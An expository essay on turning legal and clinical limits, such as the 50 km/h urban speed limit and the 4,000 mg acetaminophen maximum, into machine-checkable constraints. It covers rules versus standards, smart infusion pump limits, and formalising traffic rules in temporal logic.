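# Turning legal and clinical limits into constraints that AI systems can check

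## What a machine-checkable limit consists of

Legislators, regulators, drug makers and hospitals write speed limits, maximum drug doses and similar bounds on conduct for people to read. A driver or a nurse fills in whatever the text leaves open. Software now does part of that work when it steers cars, recommends drugs and runs the pumps that deliver them. Some of this software consists of AI models, whose behaviour comes from data rather than a programmer's instructions. For any such system to stay within a limit, somebody has to translate the limit into a condition that a computer can test. "Encoding" means both this translation and the resulting condition.

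A computer can easily compare two numbers, but a speed limit of 50 km/h or a maximum daily painkiller dose of 4,000 mg supplies only one of them. The limit doesn't supply the actual speed or dose, or specify when the comparison applies.

The *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), Germany's national road traffic regulation from the Bundesministerium der Justiz, limits motor vehicles to 50 km/h inside built-up areas "even under the most favourable circumstances". Drivers must go slower when the road, traffic, visibility or weather demands it. Traffic signs override the general limit, and a police officer's directions override the signs. The police, the fire service and the armed forces are exempt when their duties urgently require it, and ambulance crews are exempt when they must hurry to save a life. A program that tests only whether the speed is above 50 would pass a car doing 45 past a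 30 km/h sign and wrongly flag an exempt ambulance for exceeding 50.

The 4,000 mg limit comes from *Acetaminophen Injection*, the label that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for a hospital form of acetaminophen, the American name for the painkiller paracetamol. The limit applies to adults and adolescents who weigh at least 50 kg. Below that weight, the maximum is 75 mg per kilogram, so a 40 kg patient may have up to 3,000 mg. The total includes acetaminophen given by any route and in any product, including tablets the patient took before reaching the hospital.

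Even the word "day" has to be defined. The label's summary gives the limit "per day", while its dosing table gives it "in 24 hours". Suppose a patient gets 1,000 mg at 8:00, 12:00, 16:00 and 20:00, then again at midnight and at 4:00. Every dose respects the label's maximum single dose and its minimum interval of four hours. A program that restarts its count at midnight reports no breach, because it counts 4,000 mg on the first day and 2,000 mg so far on the second. Adding up the doses from the preceding 24 hours instead gives 6,000 mg.

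### The six parts

A limit that a program can check has six parts. The program compares a measured quantity with a numerical threshold. The scope sets where, when and to whom the limit applies, and exceptions lift or change the limit for cases inside that scope. The data source supplies the facts that all of these depend on, and the response is what happens when the limit is breached.

| Part | 50 km/h road | Maximum daily dose |
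|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Speed of the vehicle | Total acetaminophen over 24 hours, all routes and products |
| Threshold | 50 km/h | 4,000 mg from 50 kg body weight; 75 mg/kg below |
| Scope | Motor vehicles in a built-up area, unless a sign sets another limit | Patients aged 13 and over; children have their own figures |
| Exceptions | Emergency services on urgent duty; police directions | None that allows more; severe liver disease rules the drug out |
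| Data source | Speedometer, camera, digital map | Weight, age, diagnoses and every recorded dose |
| Response | Warning, or automatic restraint of the speed | Warning to the clinician, or refusal of the dose |

Filling in such a table takes more judgement than it may appear to, and a European rule shows where that judgement is needed. When a driver exceeds the speed limit, Intelligent Speed Assistance warns them or holds the car back. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, all new motor vehicles in the EU have needed it since 7 July 2024. The technical conditions are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021). The system assists a human driver, and the definitions don't require a learned model.

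In the regulation, the measured quantity is the "speedometer speed", the speed shown on the dashboard, which can differ from the true speed, for instance after a change of tyres. The threshold is the "perceived speed limit", meaning the limit the system has obtained from signs, roadside signals or map data. The regulation uses a separate term, "applicable speed limit", for the legal maximum. If the camera misses a sign, the perceived limit differs from the applicable one, and the car can break the law even though the system is working as designed.

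Tolerances can also raise the threshold a system checks without changing the legal limit. A speedometer reading up to 1 km/h over the perceived limit counts as equal to it, and manufacturers may add a tolerance of up to 3% before information and warnings start, which is 1.5 km/h on a 50 km/h road.

The scope of a limit is easy to encode when the law ties it to something visible. Austria also has a general limit of 50 km/h in built-up areas, and a ruling on the legal database JUSLINE equates the built-up area with the road network between the signs that mark the start and end of a place. A program can therefore check for the signs and doesn't need to count houses. Regional differences are harder to encode. Where limits vary between the regions of a country, the European Commission lets manufacturers use the more common limit throughout, even though it will be wrong in some places.

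Exceptions need their own part of the limit because they can overturn a conclusion already reached. Grimmelmann (2022) notes in *Programming Languages and Law* that many legal conclusions are defeasible: they hold on present knowledge but fail if a known exception turns out to apply. For example, the conclusion that a vehicle doing over 50 in a built-up area is in breach has to be withdrawn if the vehicle turns out to be a fire engine on a call. In classical logic, no further fact can overturn an established conclusion, so languages built on it can express such exceptions only in roundabout ways. Some researchers have therefore designed programming languages for law with exceptions as a basic feature.

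The data source limits how well the other components can work in practice. A speed assistance system must recognise a numerical speed sign within two seconds of passing it, and at 50 km/h a car covers about 28 metres in that time. The requirement applies only to signs that are undamaged, unobstructed and correctly placed, and limits painted on the road do not count as signs. When the system has no limit to work with, it must signal this to the driver, and if it displays an assumed limit, it must put a question mark next to the number. The same problem arises in a dosing program when nobody has recorded the patient's weight. The test can therefore return "unknown" as well as "within the limit" or "in breach", and the encoding has to include a response to all three.

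### Why a learned policy needs the limit separately

Many driving systems and some dose recommenders contain a learned policy, a mapping from situations to actions that developers fitted to data rather than wrote by hand. In a common method, developers collect records of situations and what a person did in each, such as camera images and the speed the driver chose. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, which may run to millions or billions, until the model's outputs come close to the recorded actions. No step in this procedure records 50 as a boundary.

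Models trained on records of human behaviour learn what people did. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of research on automated driving, notes that models predicting the behaviour of other road users reflect how often the drivers in the data obeyed the rules. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, so the models predict stopping, but people often exceed speed limits by a small margin without legal consequences. The same applies to a policy that imitates drivers. If the recorded traffic runs at 55 in a 50 zone, a policy that imitates it well will drive at about 55. A dose recommender fitted to a hospital's prescribing records would likewise learn the hospital's habits, including its mistakes.

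A limit can also appear as text in an AI system's training data. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has very probably been trained on traffic codes and drug labels. It may be able to recite them, but that doesn't mean it will follow them. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system in which a language model interprets the traffic laws that apply at a given spot and advises the car's planning software. They warn that such models may invent rules, misinterpret exceptions or reach inconsistent conclusions. Stronger models should make these errors less often, but a low error rate on past cases doesn't guarantee that a model will handle the next unusual case correctly.

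### Three uses of an encoding

Once the limit is a separate condition, developers can apply it during training, while the system runs, and afterwards.

During training, developers can add a penalty for breaches to the loss function, the score that training pushes down. This makes outputs that break the condition less likely but does not rule them out. One project in the survey by Manas and colleagues used this method for traffic sign recognition, with logical constraints about the signs' shapes and colours. The resulting models did significantly better than ordinary ones on images that an attacker had manipulated, and about as well on normal images. Those constraints concern what a camera system may conclude and are not legal limits, but a penalty for speeding would work the same way.

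A runtime guard can check each action the policy proposes while the system runs, and block or alter any that breach a constraint. In many driving systems, a monitor tests the planned path against conditions such as "always stay within the speed limit". If the path fails, the monitor rejects it or a safety supervisor intervenes. The guard applies the same check however the policy arrived at its proposal, but the result depends on the data source. If the system perceives a limit of 80 where the sign shows 30, the guard will allow a speed of 75.

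Auditing happens after the event. Carmakers must tell the authorities that approve their vehicles the share of time or distance that drivers had speed assistance switched on, and the share they spent observing or overriding the perceived limit. The same European Commission regulation largely forbids the system to keep data on particular incidents of speeding, so the authorities learn how drivers behave as a group rather than where individual drivers sped. With hindsight, an auditor who holds the records can use a corrected map to test a journey against the limit that applied, whereas a guard can use only the perceived limit.

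### Hard and soft limits

Hospitals have long used two kinds of response when a dose falls outside a limit. A smart infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a programmed rate, checks the programmed dose against a drug library, the table of permitted doses and rates that the hospital has loaded into it. The check uses ordinary software with no learned model. The glossary in *Get smart, Canada* (Sproul and Newman, 2023) defines a hard limit as one that nobody can override at the pump and a soft limit as one that warns the practitioner, who may then go ahead. The same distinction fits any constraint on an AI system. Speed assistance in a car is a soft limit because the driver can switch it off, though it comes back on the next time the car starts.

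Whether a limit is hard or soft makes a large difference to what people do. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions and found that staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts. The records cover one type of pump from 2014 to 2020, and the researchers work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer. They could not tell whether the overrides were justified, and many alerts may have concerned dose changes that the clinicians intended. Hard limits accounted for 68% of what the study calls "good catches", alerts after which somebody changed the programming. That share is somewhat inflated, because the study counted every attempt to exceed a hard limit as a catch.

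*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, a smaller study, looked at the reasons for such attempts with pumps used for newborn babies between 2014 and 2016. Staff overrode 8,075 of the 10,168 alerts about soft maximums. They also tried 160 times to exceed a hard maximum, with doses up to 29 times too high. The researchers examined 20 of these attempts by hand and judged 15 to be real discrepancies. The other five probably came from staff trying to fill the tubing quickly before an infusion. The hard maximum therefore stopped some dangerous doses but also got in the way of ordinary work, and 20 cases are too few to estimate the proportion of each.

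A drug library's hard limits also apply only to infusions that use the library. In the data of Souza and colleagues, 542,051 infusions, about 4% of the total, ran in a basic mode outside it.

### Where a limit gets its force

Whether software encodes a limit as hard or soft need not match how binding the limit is, which depends on where it came from. Speed assistance encodes as soft a limit that every driver is legally required to obey, while a hospital may encode as hard a number that its own pharmacists chose.

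Statutes, which a parliament passes, have the most force. Regulations, which a ministry or agency makes under powers granted by a statute, come next. German speed law uses both. A Bundestag (2021) briefing explains that a driver who exceeds the limit intentionally or negligently commits a regulatory offence under the Road Traffic Act, a statute. A separate regulation on fines sets the penalties, which depend on the size of the excess and can include a driving ban. The 50 km/h limit is in the road traffic regulation, which also empowers local road authorities to restrict traffic on particular roads. A speed check can establish that a car exceeded the limit, but not that the driver did so intentionally or negligently, so it cannot establish the offence.

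Type approval is an authority's certification, before sale, that a vehicle or component meets the rules. Its conditions bind the manufacturer. If a speed assistance system routinely took three seconds to recognise a sign, it would fail the two-second requirement, and the manufacturer would be responsible. A driver who ignores a warning from an approved system does not breach a type-approval condition, but may still be fined for speeding.

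A regulator approves the text of a drug label, but doctors in the United States may generally prescribe outside it, so a 4,000 mg maximum does not bind a doctor the way a 50 km/h limit binds a driver. The wording also varies in strength. The FDA label instructs clinicians not to exceed the maximum daily dose, advises caution in patients with alcoholism or chronic malnutrition, and notes that a lower total "may be warranted" in severe kidney impairment. Only the maximum comes with a number. "Use caution" is closer to what lawyers call a standard, which leaves the decision to be made case by case, and it gives a program no number to compare a dose with.

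Clinical guidelines make recommendations. For example, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organisation, issued *ISMP Guidelines for Optimizing Safe Implementation and Use of Smart Infusion Pumps* (2020), which is listed on PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. The guidelines advise hospitals on drug libraries, among other things, and have no legal force of their own.

Local hospital policy has the narrowest scope, but it is what the pump enforces. Sproul and Newman call the limits in a drug library "facility-established", and these limits can differ between care areas within one hospital. When staff move a pump from intensive care to an ordinary ward and select the ward's settings, the pump may block a dose it accepted an hour earlier.

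## Rules, standards and how much a legal text settles

Legal theorists call a norm like a fixed maximum dose a rule, and one like "use caution" a standard. People who write about automated law often say that software can apply the rules but humans should apply the standards. This division assumes that most rules settle more than they do.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is settled, whereas lawyers often distinguish them by precision. A norm is a rule to the extent that lawmakers settle its content before people act, and a standard to the extent that a judge or official settles it afterwards. A ban on driving above 55 miles per hour on expressways is a rule because the court only has to determine how fast the car was going. A ban on driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard because the court must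 also decide which speeds were excessive on that road and in that weather.

On this definition, most norms are a mixture of the two, and the mix can change over time. If an appeal court holds that 70 was excessive in heavy rain, later drivers on wet expressways have something close to a rule. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes when lawmakers supply detail from precision, meaning how finely the law sorts different kinds of behaviour. A rule can therefore be very complicated, like a table of speeds by vehicle, road and weather, and a standard can be simple if the court may consider only one factor.

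### What deciding early costs

Settling the content of a law in advance takes research, drafting and negotiation. Leaving it open saves that work but passes it on to everyone who later has to apply the law. Kaplow's comparison comes down to a few symbols. Let *R* be the cost of writing the rule and *r* the cost of applying it once, let *S* and *s* be the same costs for the standard, and let *n* be the number of applications. The rule costs *R* + *rn* in total and the standard costs *S* + *sn*, so the rule is cheaper when

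*n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose a rule costs 1,000,000 to write and 10 to apply, while a standard costs 200,000 to write and 50 to apply. The rule costs 800,000 more to write but saves 40 per application, so it is cheaper overall if it is applied more than 20,000 times.

| Applications | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,050,000 | 450,000 |
| 20,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
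| 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 5,200,000 |

"Applications" here include a driver working out how fast to go and a lawyer advising a client, as well as court cases. Driving speed is therefore an obvious subject for rules, since millions of people apply speed limits every day. Standards make more sense for conduct that is rare or varied, because a court then has to work out answers only for the situations that come up.

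A program can apply a rule for almost nothing, but somebody has to pay to encode it. If encoding the rule cost another 200,000 and reduced the cost of each application from 10 to zero, the crossing point would stay at 20,000 applications, and each application after that would save 50 instead of 40. That explains much of the appeal of automating high-volume rules, but the saving is only worth having if the program applies the same norm that the lawmakers wrote.

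The formula also leaves out the harm wrong answers do. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why every rule produces some wrong answers. A rule applies to a category that usually goes along with the harm its makers care about. For example, a restaurant may ban dogs to spare its customers a nuisance. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it lets in a screaming adult. Similarly, a 50 km/h limit forbids driving at 55 on an empty, dry street, where that may be safe, and by itself permits driving at 50 past a school in fog.

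Better drafting can reduce these errors, but in Schauer's view any system of rules will produce some. If officials set a rule aside whenever its purpose called for a different result, they would be applying the purpose directly and the rule would have no effect. Lawmakers accept some bad results because they want predictability and don't always trust the people who would otherwise decide.

The calculation can also include losses from bad results. Suppose the rule's poor fit causes an average loss of 15 per application, and the standard causes none. The rule's cost per application rises from 10 to 25, and the crossing point moves from 20,000 to 32,000 applications. At a loss of 40 or more, the rule never becomes cheaper than the standard. Judges also make mistakes when they apply standards, so the comparison is rarely this favourable to standards. Kaplow warns that people who claim rules fit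 badly are usually comparing a simple rule with a complex standard. A more detailed rule would fit better and cost more to write.

Even a well-fitting rule can leave some cases unsettled, because it is written in general words. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that such words have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, a feature he called "open texture". His example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers a car but may or may not cover a bicycle, a toy car or roller skates. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and until a new case comes up they may not have decided what they want. The number 50 in the German limit has no open texture, but a program that applies the limit must also apply open-textured words, such as "urgently" in the exemption for fire engines.

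### An argument for encoding only rules

The usual argument is that developers should encode the rules and leave the standards out, because only rules can be encoded.

The posted number is only one part of the law on speed, even though speed limits ought to be the best case for the first premise. American law, like German law, also requires drivers to slow down when conditions demand it. According to a self-help page from Anthem EAP, police in every US state can ticket a driver who is at or below the posted limit if the speed is unsafe for the conditions. The legal effect of exceeding the posted number also varies from place to place. Another Anthem EAP page, *Fight Your Speeding Ticket*, distinguishes "absolute" limits from "presumed" ones. Exceeding an absolute limit breaks the law, while exceeding a presumed limit only creates a presumption that the speed was unsafe, which the driver may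 try to rebut. Checking compliance with the same posted number can therefore require different programs in different places.

Police practice also shifts the threshold. Most American officers allow a margin of 5 to 10 mph before they write a ticket, according to *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (Ars Technica, 2013). Authorities that use cameras have to set this margin as an exact number. New York City's school-zone cameras are set to catch drivers going more than 10 mph over the limit, according to a U.S. Department of Transportation summary. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2019) studied speed cameras in a suburb of Prague, where the police automatically ticketed drivers going more than 14 km/h over the limit. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, according to *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog,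 Conti and colleagues, 2015).

Lawmakers may set a speed limit expecting lax enforcement. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, Van Doren describes a Maryland interstate with a 55 mph limit, where a driver who kept to 55 would risk being hit from behind. Van Doren suggests that strict limits with little enforcement might be "optimal hypocrisy". If lawmakers chose the limit this way, a program that enforces it exactly applies a harsher rule than drivers have faced in practice.

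### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

*Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013) describes an experiment that showed how much a speed limit leaves open to interpretation. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 third-year computer science students with no legal training to turn speed limits into code. Hartzog was a law professor, and the other three taught at West Point, the US military academy. They gave each student the speeds that a Toyota Prius's on-board computer had recorded during a real commute, along with the speed limits, which the researchers had compiled by hand. Working alone, each student had two weeks to write a program that found the violations and issued mock tickets.

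The researchers split the students into three groups. One group had to implement the "letter of the law" and another the "intent of the law". The third group received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy, and the researchers also talked them through it.

The commute lasted 66 minutes, and the driver rarely exceeded the speed limit and never by more than 10 mph. *Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) reports that the letter-of-the-law group issued 498 tickets for this drive and the intent-of-the-law group issued one. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, some programs issued no tickets, while at the other extreme a ticket was issued for every sensor reading above the limit. The programs in the group with the specification varied less, but they still differed.

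Most of the spread came from a few choices that the speed limit doesn't settle. The programmers had to decide whether each reading above the limit was an offence or a run of such readings counted as one, whether to allow a tolerance, and whether a longer violation was more serious. Different choices can give very different answers. Suppose a sensor takes one reading per second, and a driver in a 55 mph zone does 58 for two minutes, drops to 54 for three seconds, then does 58 for another minute.

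| How the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 55 is an offence | 180 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 55 is an offence | 2 |
| Stretches less than ten seconds apart are one offence | 1 |
| Speeds up to 5 mph over the limit are tolerated | 0 |

All four programs use the right speed and the right limit. A police officer with a radar gun never had to choose among their ways of counting offences, because the officer took one reading and wrote one ticket. The legislature had no reason to define how many offences a minute of speeding counts as until machines could record the whole minute.

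People are used to some tolerance in how speed limits are enforced, but there is also a practical reason for it. Practical Ethics notes that the test car went over the limit on hilly roads even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit. A program without a tolerance would ticket a driver who had done about as much as a driver can to comply.

The gap between 498 and 1 exaggerates how much the programmers disagreed, because much of it reflects the different instructions the researchers gave the two groups. The variation that remained among students who shared a lawyer-checked specification is better evidence that the rule left questions open. It is also evidence that a specification helps. The programmers were all students working from one drive, so the spread could easily be larger or smaller elsewhere. A modern AI coding system could write any of these programs in minutes, but it would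 have to make the same choices, because a record of a car's speed doesn't show how many offences the legislature wanted to count.

Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report on the talk in which Hartzog and Conti presented the work, says that none of the students wanted to drive on roads policed by their own programs, except one, who was willing if she could build in a back door for herself. The researchers concluded that details that look minor need a decision from someone with the authority to make rules. They warned against outsourcing the coding, and proposed that a committee set the requirements and that the code be open to inspection.

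Baseball's rulebook defines the strike zone as the space over home plate between a point just below the batter's kneecap and the midpoint between shoulders and trouser top. Officials have to judge whether the ball passed through it. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) follows Major League Baseball's seven-year attempt to hand that judgement to a system of 12 high-speed cameras and computer vision. The zone the system enforces differs from the one in the rulebook, partly because umpires had always called a somewhat different zone, which players had come to regard as the real one. The league settled on an arrangement in which umpires make every call and teams can appeal a few of them to the cameras. In the league's 2024 survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred this arrangement, and 8% wanted the machine to make all the calls.

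Wang and colleagues conclude that such a technology is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. This view fits baseball well because the league controls both the rulebook and the cameras and can make them match. It fits cars less well, because a manufacturer that encodes a slightly different speed limit has not changed the legal limit, and its customers can still get tickets.

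A comparison between a speed and a number can be encoded, and so can a counting method or tolerance once someone has chosen one, but the legal text often doesn't specify one. Writing law in code from the start would expose only some of these gaps. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), which examines European traffic regulations, warns that numerical provisions in law tend to have odd mathematical consequences, some of which would go unnoticed in code too. The formal languages that specialists use to state traffic law exactly have the same problem.

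### What can be done with a standard

The second premise, that standards cannot be encoded, is nearly true by definition. Kaplow defines a rule as a norm whose content is settled before anyone acts, and encoding a norm as a fixed condition settles its content in that way. Anyone who encodes "drive at a safe speed" therefore replaces it with a new rule. Hartzog and colleagues make the same point about automated enforcement, which they say requires people to make all contextual decisions in advance.

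Such a stand-in can still be useful, and the German regulation already contains some. Drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see, and when fog, snow or rain cuts visibility below 50 metres, they may not exceed 50 km/h. The first rule takes only a little physics to encode. A car travelling at *v* metres per second, with a reaction time of *t* seconds and braking at *a* metres per second squared, needs *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. If the driver can see 60 metres ahead and reacts in one second, the highest speed that passes the test is about 82 km/h on a dry road, with *a* at 7, and about 66 km/h on a wet road, with *a* at 4.

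A runtime guard could apply that test many times a second, more consistently than a human driver could. But somebody had to choose the one second and the braking rate, and the test covers only part of the duty. It doesn't account for a child on the pavement who is about to chase a ball, for example. A speed that fails the test is almost certainly too fast, but passing doesn't establish that a speed is safe. Encoding works for this standard as long as developers treat a pass as a minimum requirement rather than proof that the car has complied.

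Replacing a standard with a single number is riskier. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) describes an AI financial adviser whose designers want it to serve a client saving for retirement. They tell it to maximise the client's expected wealth, and it adopts an extremely risky investment strategy. The client wants a comfortable retirement, so the designers change the goal to the probability of reaching a comfortable minimum. The second objective is better, but it still only approximates what the client wants, and the designers discover the flaw in the first only after seeing the adviser's strategy.

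The paper proposes instructing language models through legal standards directly. That would get around the second premise, since a model can judge whether a particular speed was careful without anyone first reducing "careful" to a condition. The model would decide what the standard requires after seeing the facts, roughly as a court does. Language models have become much better since 2023, so it would be unwise to base the case against automating standards on their inability to apply one. But nobody can know in advance what such a model will count as careful, so its judgement can't replace a constraint that an engineer can test before a car goes on sale. This is a practical problem in Britain, where the law measures self-driving cars against careful and competent human drivers.

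Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because leaving a standard out of the program leaves it to human judgement only if a human is there to exercise that judgement. Suppose a developer encodes the 50 km/h limit but leaves out the duty to drive at a speed that suits the conditions, because that duty is a standard. The car's guard would then let it drive at 50 in thick fog. The engineers could correctly report that the car never exceeds 50 km/h, but it would still be breaking the law by driving too fast for the conditions.

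Drug labels can lead to the opposite mistake, which is treating a standard as a rule. A program can easily apply the 4,000 mg maximum for acetaminophen, but that maximum does not bind doctors. If a patient is harmed after a higher dose, a court will usually ask whether the doctor acted with the care expected of a competent doctor. That is a standard, and the label is only part of the evidence. A hospital that encodes 4,000 mg as a hard limit therefore creates a prohibition that the law does not contain. A soft limit, which doctors can override, is closer to the legal position. The hospital may still have good reasons for a hard limit, since few patients benefit from more than 4,000 mg. But hard limits can do harm when doctors often have to adapt a drug's dose. Patients on long-term opioids were harmed in this way when others turned a guideline's cautionary threshold into a ceiling.

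Developers would do better to classify each part of a norm separately than to classify the norm as a whole. For the speed limit, the law fixes a number, leaves open how to count offences, and deliberately lets the duty of care depend on the circumstances. A dosage maximum also contains a number, but not always an obligation to stay below it.

### Would cheap prediction make the choice unnecessary?

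In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predict that the choice between rules and standards will disappear. They argue that lawmakers accept crude rules, or vague standards that leave citizens unsure what the law requires, because determining the right answer for every situation in advance takes too much effort. In their account, machine prediction is making those answers easy to produce, and communication technology can deliver them when people need them. A legislature could then state its goal, such as a balance of safety and travel time, and let a system turn that goal into an exact instruction for each situation, which Casey and Niblett call a microdirective.

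*Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives* (2020) reproduces their example of a speed limit. A driver with twelve years of experience, on the road at 3:27 p.m. on a rainy Tuesday, sees a limit of 51.2 mph on the dashboard. Another driver, or the same one an hour later, would see a different number. In the earlier formula, the cost of writing a detailed law, the cost of applying it and the loss from poor fit would fall together.

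By Kaplow's definition, a microdirective is a rule, since the driver receives its content before acting. Casey and Niblett predict that extremely complex rules will become feasible, which is a reasonable forecast about the factual side of the problem. A system with enough data could estimate how the risk of a crash rises with speed on a given road in the rain. But the figure of 51.2 also depends on how many minutes of delay are worth a given reduction in risk, which crash data cannot determine. Robinson, in *A Normative Evaluation of Algorithmic Law*, describes law of this kind as calibrated to produce "some balance of outcomes". Casey and Niblett leave the goal to lawmakers, but a goal such as "safe and efficient roads" is itself a standard. Somebody would have to turn it into numbers before the system could produce any directive, and that person would be making much of the law.

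Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar and philosopher of technology, raises a more basic objection in *Code-Driven Law* (2020), arguing that people can contest written law because natural language stays open to interpretation. A driver can tell a court that a provision does not cover the case, or that its purpose supports the opposite result, and the court has to respond. When software applies and enforces a norm in one step, the programmer's interpretation takes effect before anyone can contest it. Hildebrandt also worries that code fixes today's interpretation for cases nobody has yet seen, and that systems that learn from earlier decisions carry the patterns in those decisions forward. Crootof (2019) warns of a closely related danger in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*.

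This objection applies to some uses more than others. McBride and Diver's *COHUBICOL Research Study on Computational Law*, from a project that Hildebrandt led, places efforts to turn rules into code on a spectrum. The spectrum runs from machine-readable markup, through software that checks draft laws for logical errors, to laws that officials write in special-purpose languages from the start. With markup, the written text remains authoritative, and Hildebrandt's argument hardly applies. Microdirectives go further than anything on this spectrum, because the driver never sees a general text.

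Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, argued in 2019 that some parts of law need a person. He accepts that software works well where both the law and the facts are clear, as in much tax preparation. But he thinks that someone who loses a licence or a claim should be able to appeal, and should get reasons in ordinary language from a person who takes responsibility for them. On this view, even a perfectly accurate prediction of a judge's decision would not replace the judge, because it does not justify the decision and nobody is responsible for it.

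The best reply to both objections starts with the flaws of the present system. A driver stopped for going too fast for the conditions learns what speed the law required only after breaking it. The police may stop that driver and let the next one go for reasons that nobody writes down. Hartzog and colleagues, who want to preserve human discretion, concede that automation can reduce biased enforcement. A directive that arrives in advance would at least give fair warning, and it need not rule out a hearing afterwards. A legislature could make 51.2 mph a presumed speed limit, so that a driver who went faster could still explain why to a human judge. That would answer most of Pasquale's objection and part of Hildebrandt's.

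Updating microdirectives faster than parliaments amend statutes does not fully address the worry about the future, because updates need evidence and a successful system would produce less of it. If nearly every driver in the rain keeps to 51.2, the records will contain little about what happens at 58, and courts will hear few cases that might lead them to rethink the balance. Regulators could deliberately vary the directives to find out, but they would be using the law to experiment on the public.

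An automated car has to travel at some exact speed at every moment, and a duty to suit the conditions doesn't specify one. Its developers must therefore compute a number even though this debate is unresolved, and in doing so they produce something much like a microdirective. Hildebrandt's and Pasquale's objections become serious when a manufacturer or a court treats the computed speed as the final answer to whether the car was driving lawfully, but neither is a reason to avoid the computation.

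## Writing traffic law as formal conditions

A car's computer receives new speed readings many times a second, so a condition like "speed ≤ 50" may be true at one moment and false at the next. Traffic law mostly governs longer stretches of driving. Drivers must stay within the limit the whole time, wait until the light turns green, and cross a lane line without lingering on it. Engineers mostly encode rules like these in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for conditions that must hold over time.

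### Always, eventually and until

A formula in temporal logic is built from statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the light is red" or "speed ≤ 50". The connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" combine these into larger statements. Temporal operators apply a statement across a trace, which is a recorded or planned sequence of moments.

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) presents a system that checks a language model's driving decisions before the car carries them out, and defines the two most common operators. "Always" (G) requires a statement to hold at every moment of the trace, and "eventually" (F) requires it to hold at least once before the trace ends. Many versions also have "until", which requires one statement to hold up to the moment another becomes true, as in "Stay out of the junction until the light is green."

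These operators put events in order but don't measure the time between them. If the rule is that a car must eventually signal, a car that signals an hour later has complied. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024), a method for translating traffic rules with a language model, therefore uses metric temporal logic, which attaches a time interval to each operator. The European requirement that speed assistance recognise a sign within two seconds of passing it becomes:

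always (the car passes a speed sign → eventually, within 2 s, the system recognises it)

The arrow stands for "if … then". Signal temporal logic offers the same time bounds and suits quantities that change continuously, such as speed. Some versions also have operators that refer to the past, such as "at some point in the last three seconds". Software that monitors a car as it drives needs these operators because it only has a record of what has already happened.

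### How far a condition holds

A true-or-false check gives the same result for a car doing 51 in a 50 zone as for one doing 90. Signal temporal logic can also give a formula a robustness score, which measures by how much the formula holds (a positive score) or fails (a negative one). Manas and colleagues note that this is useful for rules such as keeping a "sufficient" distance, where the margin matters.

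Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and a car's three speed readings are 47, 49 and 52. The margin at each reading is 50 minus the speed, which gives 3, 1 and −2. "Always" takes the smallest margin, because a single reading over the limit breaks the condition. The robustness of "always (speed ≤ 50)" is therefore −2, meaning the car broke the limit by 2 km/h. "Eventually" takes the largest margin, so "eventually (speed ≤ 50)" scores 3. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

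The score leaves out how long a breach lasted. A car gets −2 whether it reaches 52 km/h once or drives at that speed for an hour, so robustness doesn't settle how many offences a stretch of speeding contains, which is the question the 52 student programmers disagreed on. The score also mixes units. If a formula joins speed and following distance with "and", the result is the lower of the two values, so −2 km/h and −6 m give −6. An engineer can rescale the two, but must first decide how many metres of distance matter as much as one km/h of speed.

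### Adding a zone and an exception

The limit applies only in a built-up area, so the formula needs a condition for the zone:

always (in the zone → speed ≤ 50)

An "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. Suppose the car leaves the zone just before the third reading. The speed of 52 no longer matters, only the margins of 3 and 1 count, and the robustness rises from −2 to 1. (A statement like "in the zone" has no natural margin, so a common convention gives it plus infinity when it is true and minus infinity when it is false.)

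*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020), which encodes German rules, separates each rule into a premise and a conclusion and puts the exceptions in the premise. With an exception for emergency vehicles, the speed limit becomes:

always ((in the zone and not on an urgent call) → speed ≤ 50)

If all three readings come from inside the zone, an ordinary car still scores −2, but a fire engine on a call complies at any speed. The rule's conclusion is the same, but it applies at different moments. Signs and police directions that override the general limit also belong in the part of the rule that sets when the conclusion applies. Each addition needs its own data, and no sensor measures whether a call is urgent.

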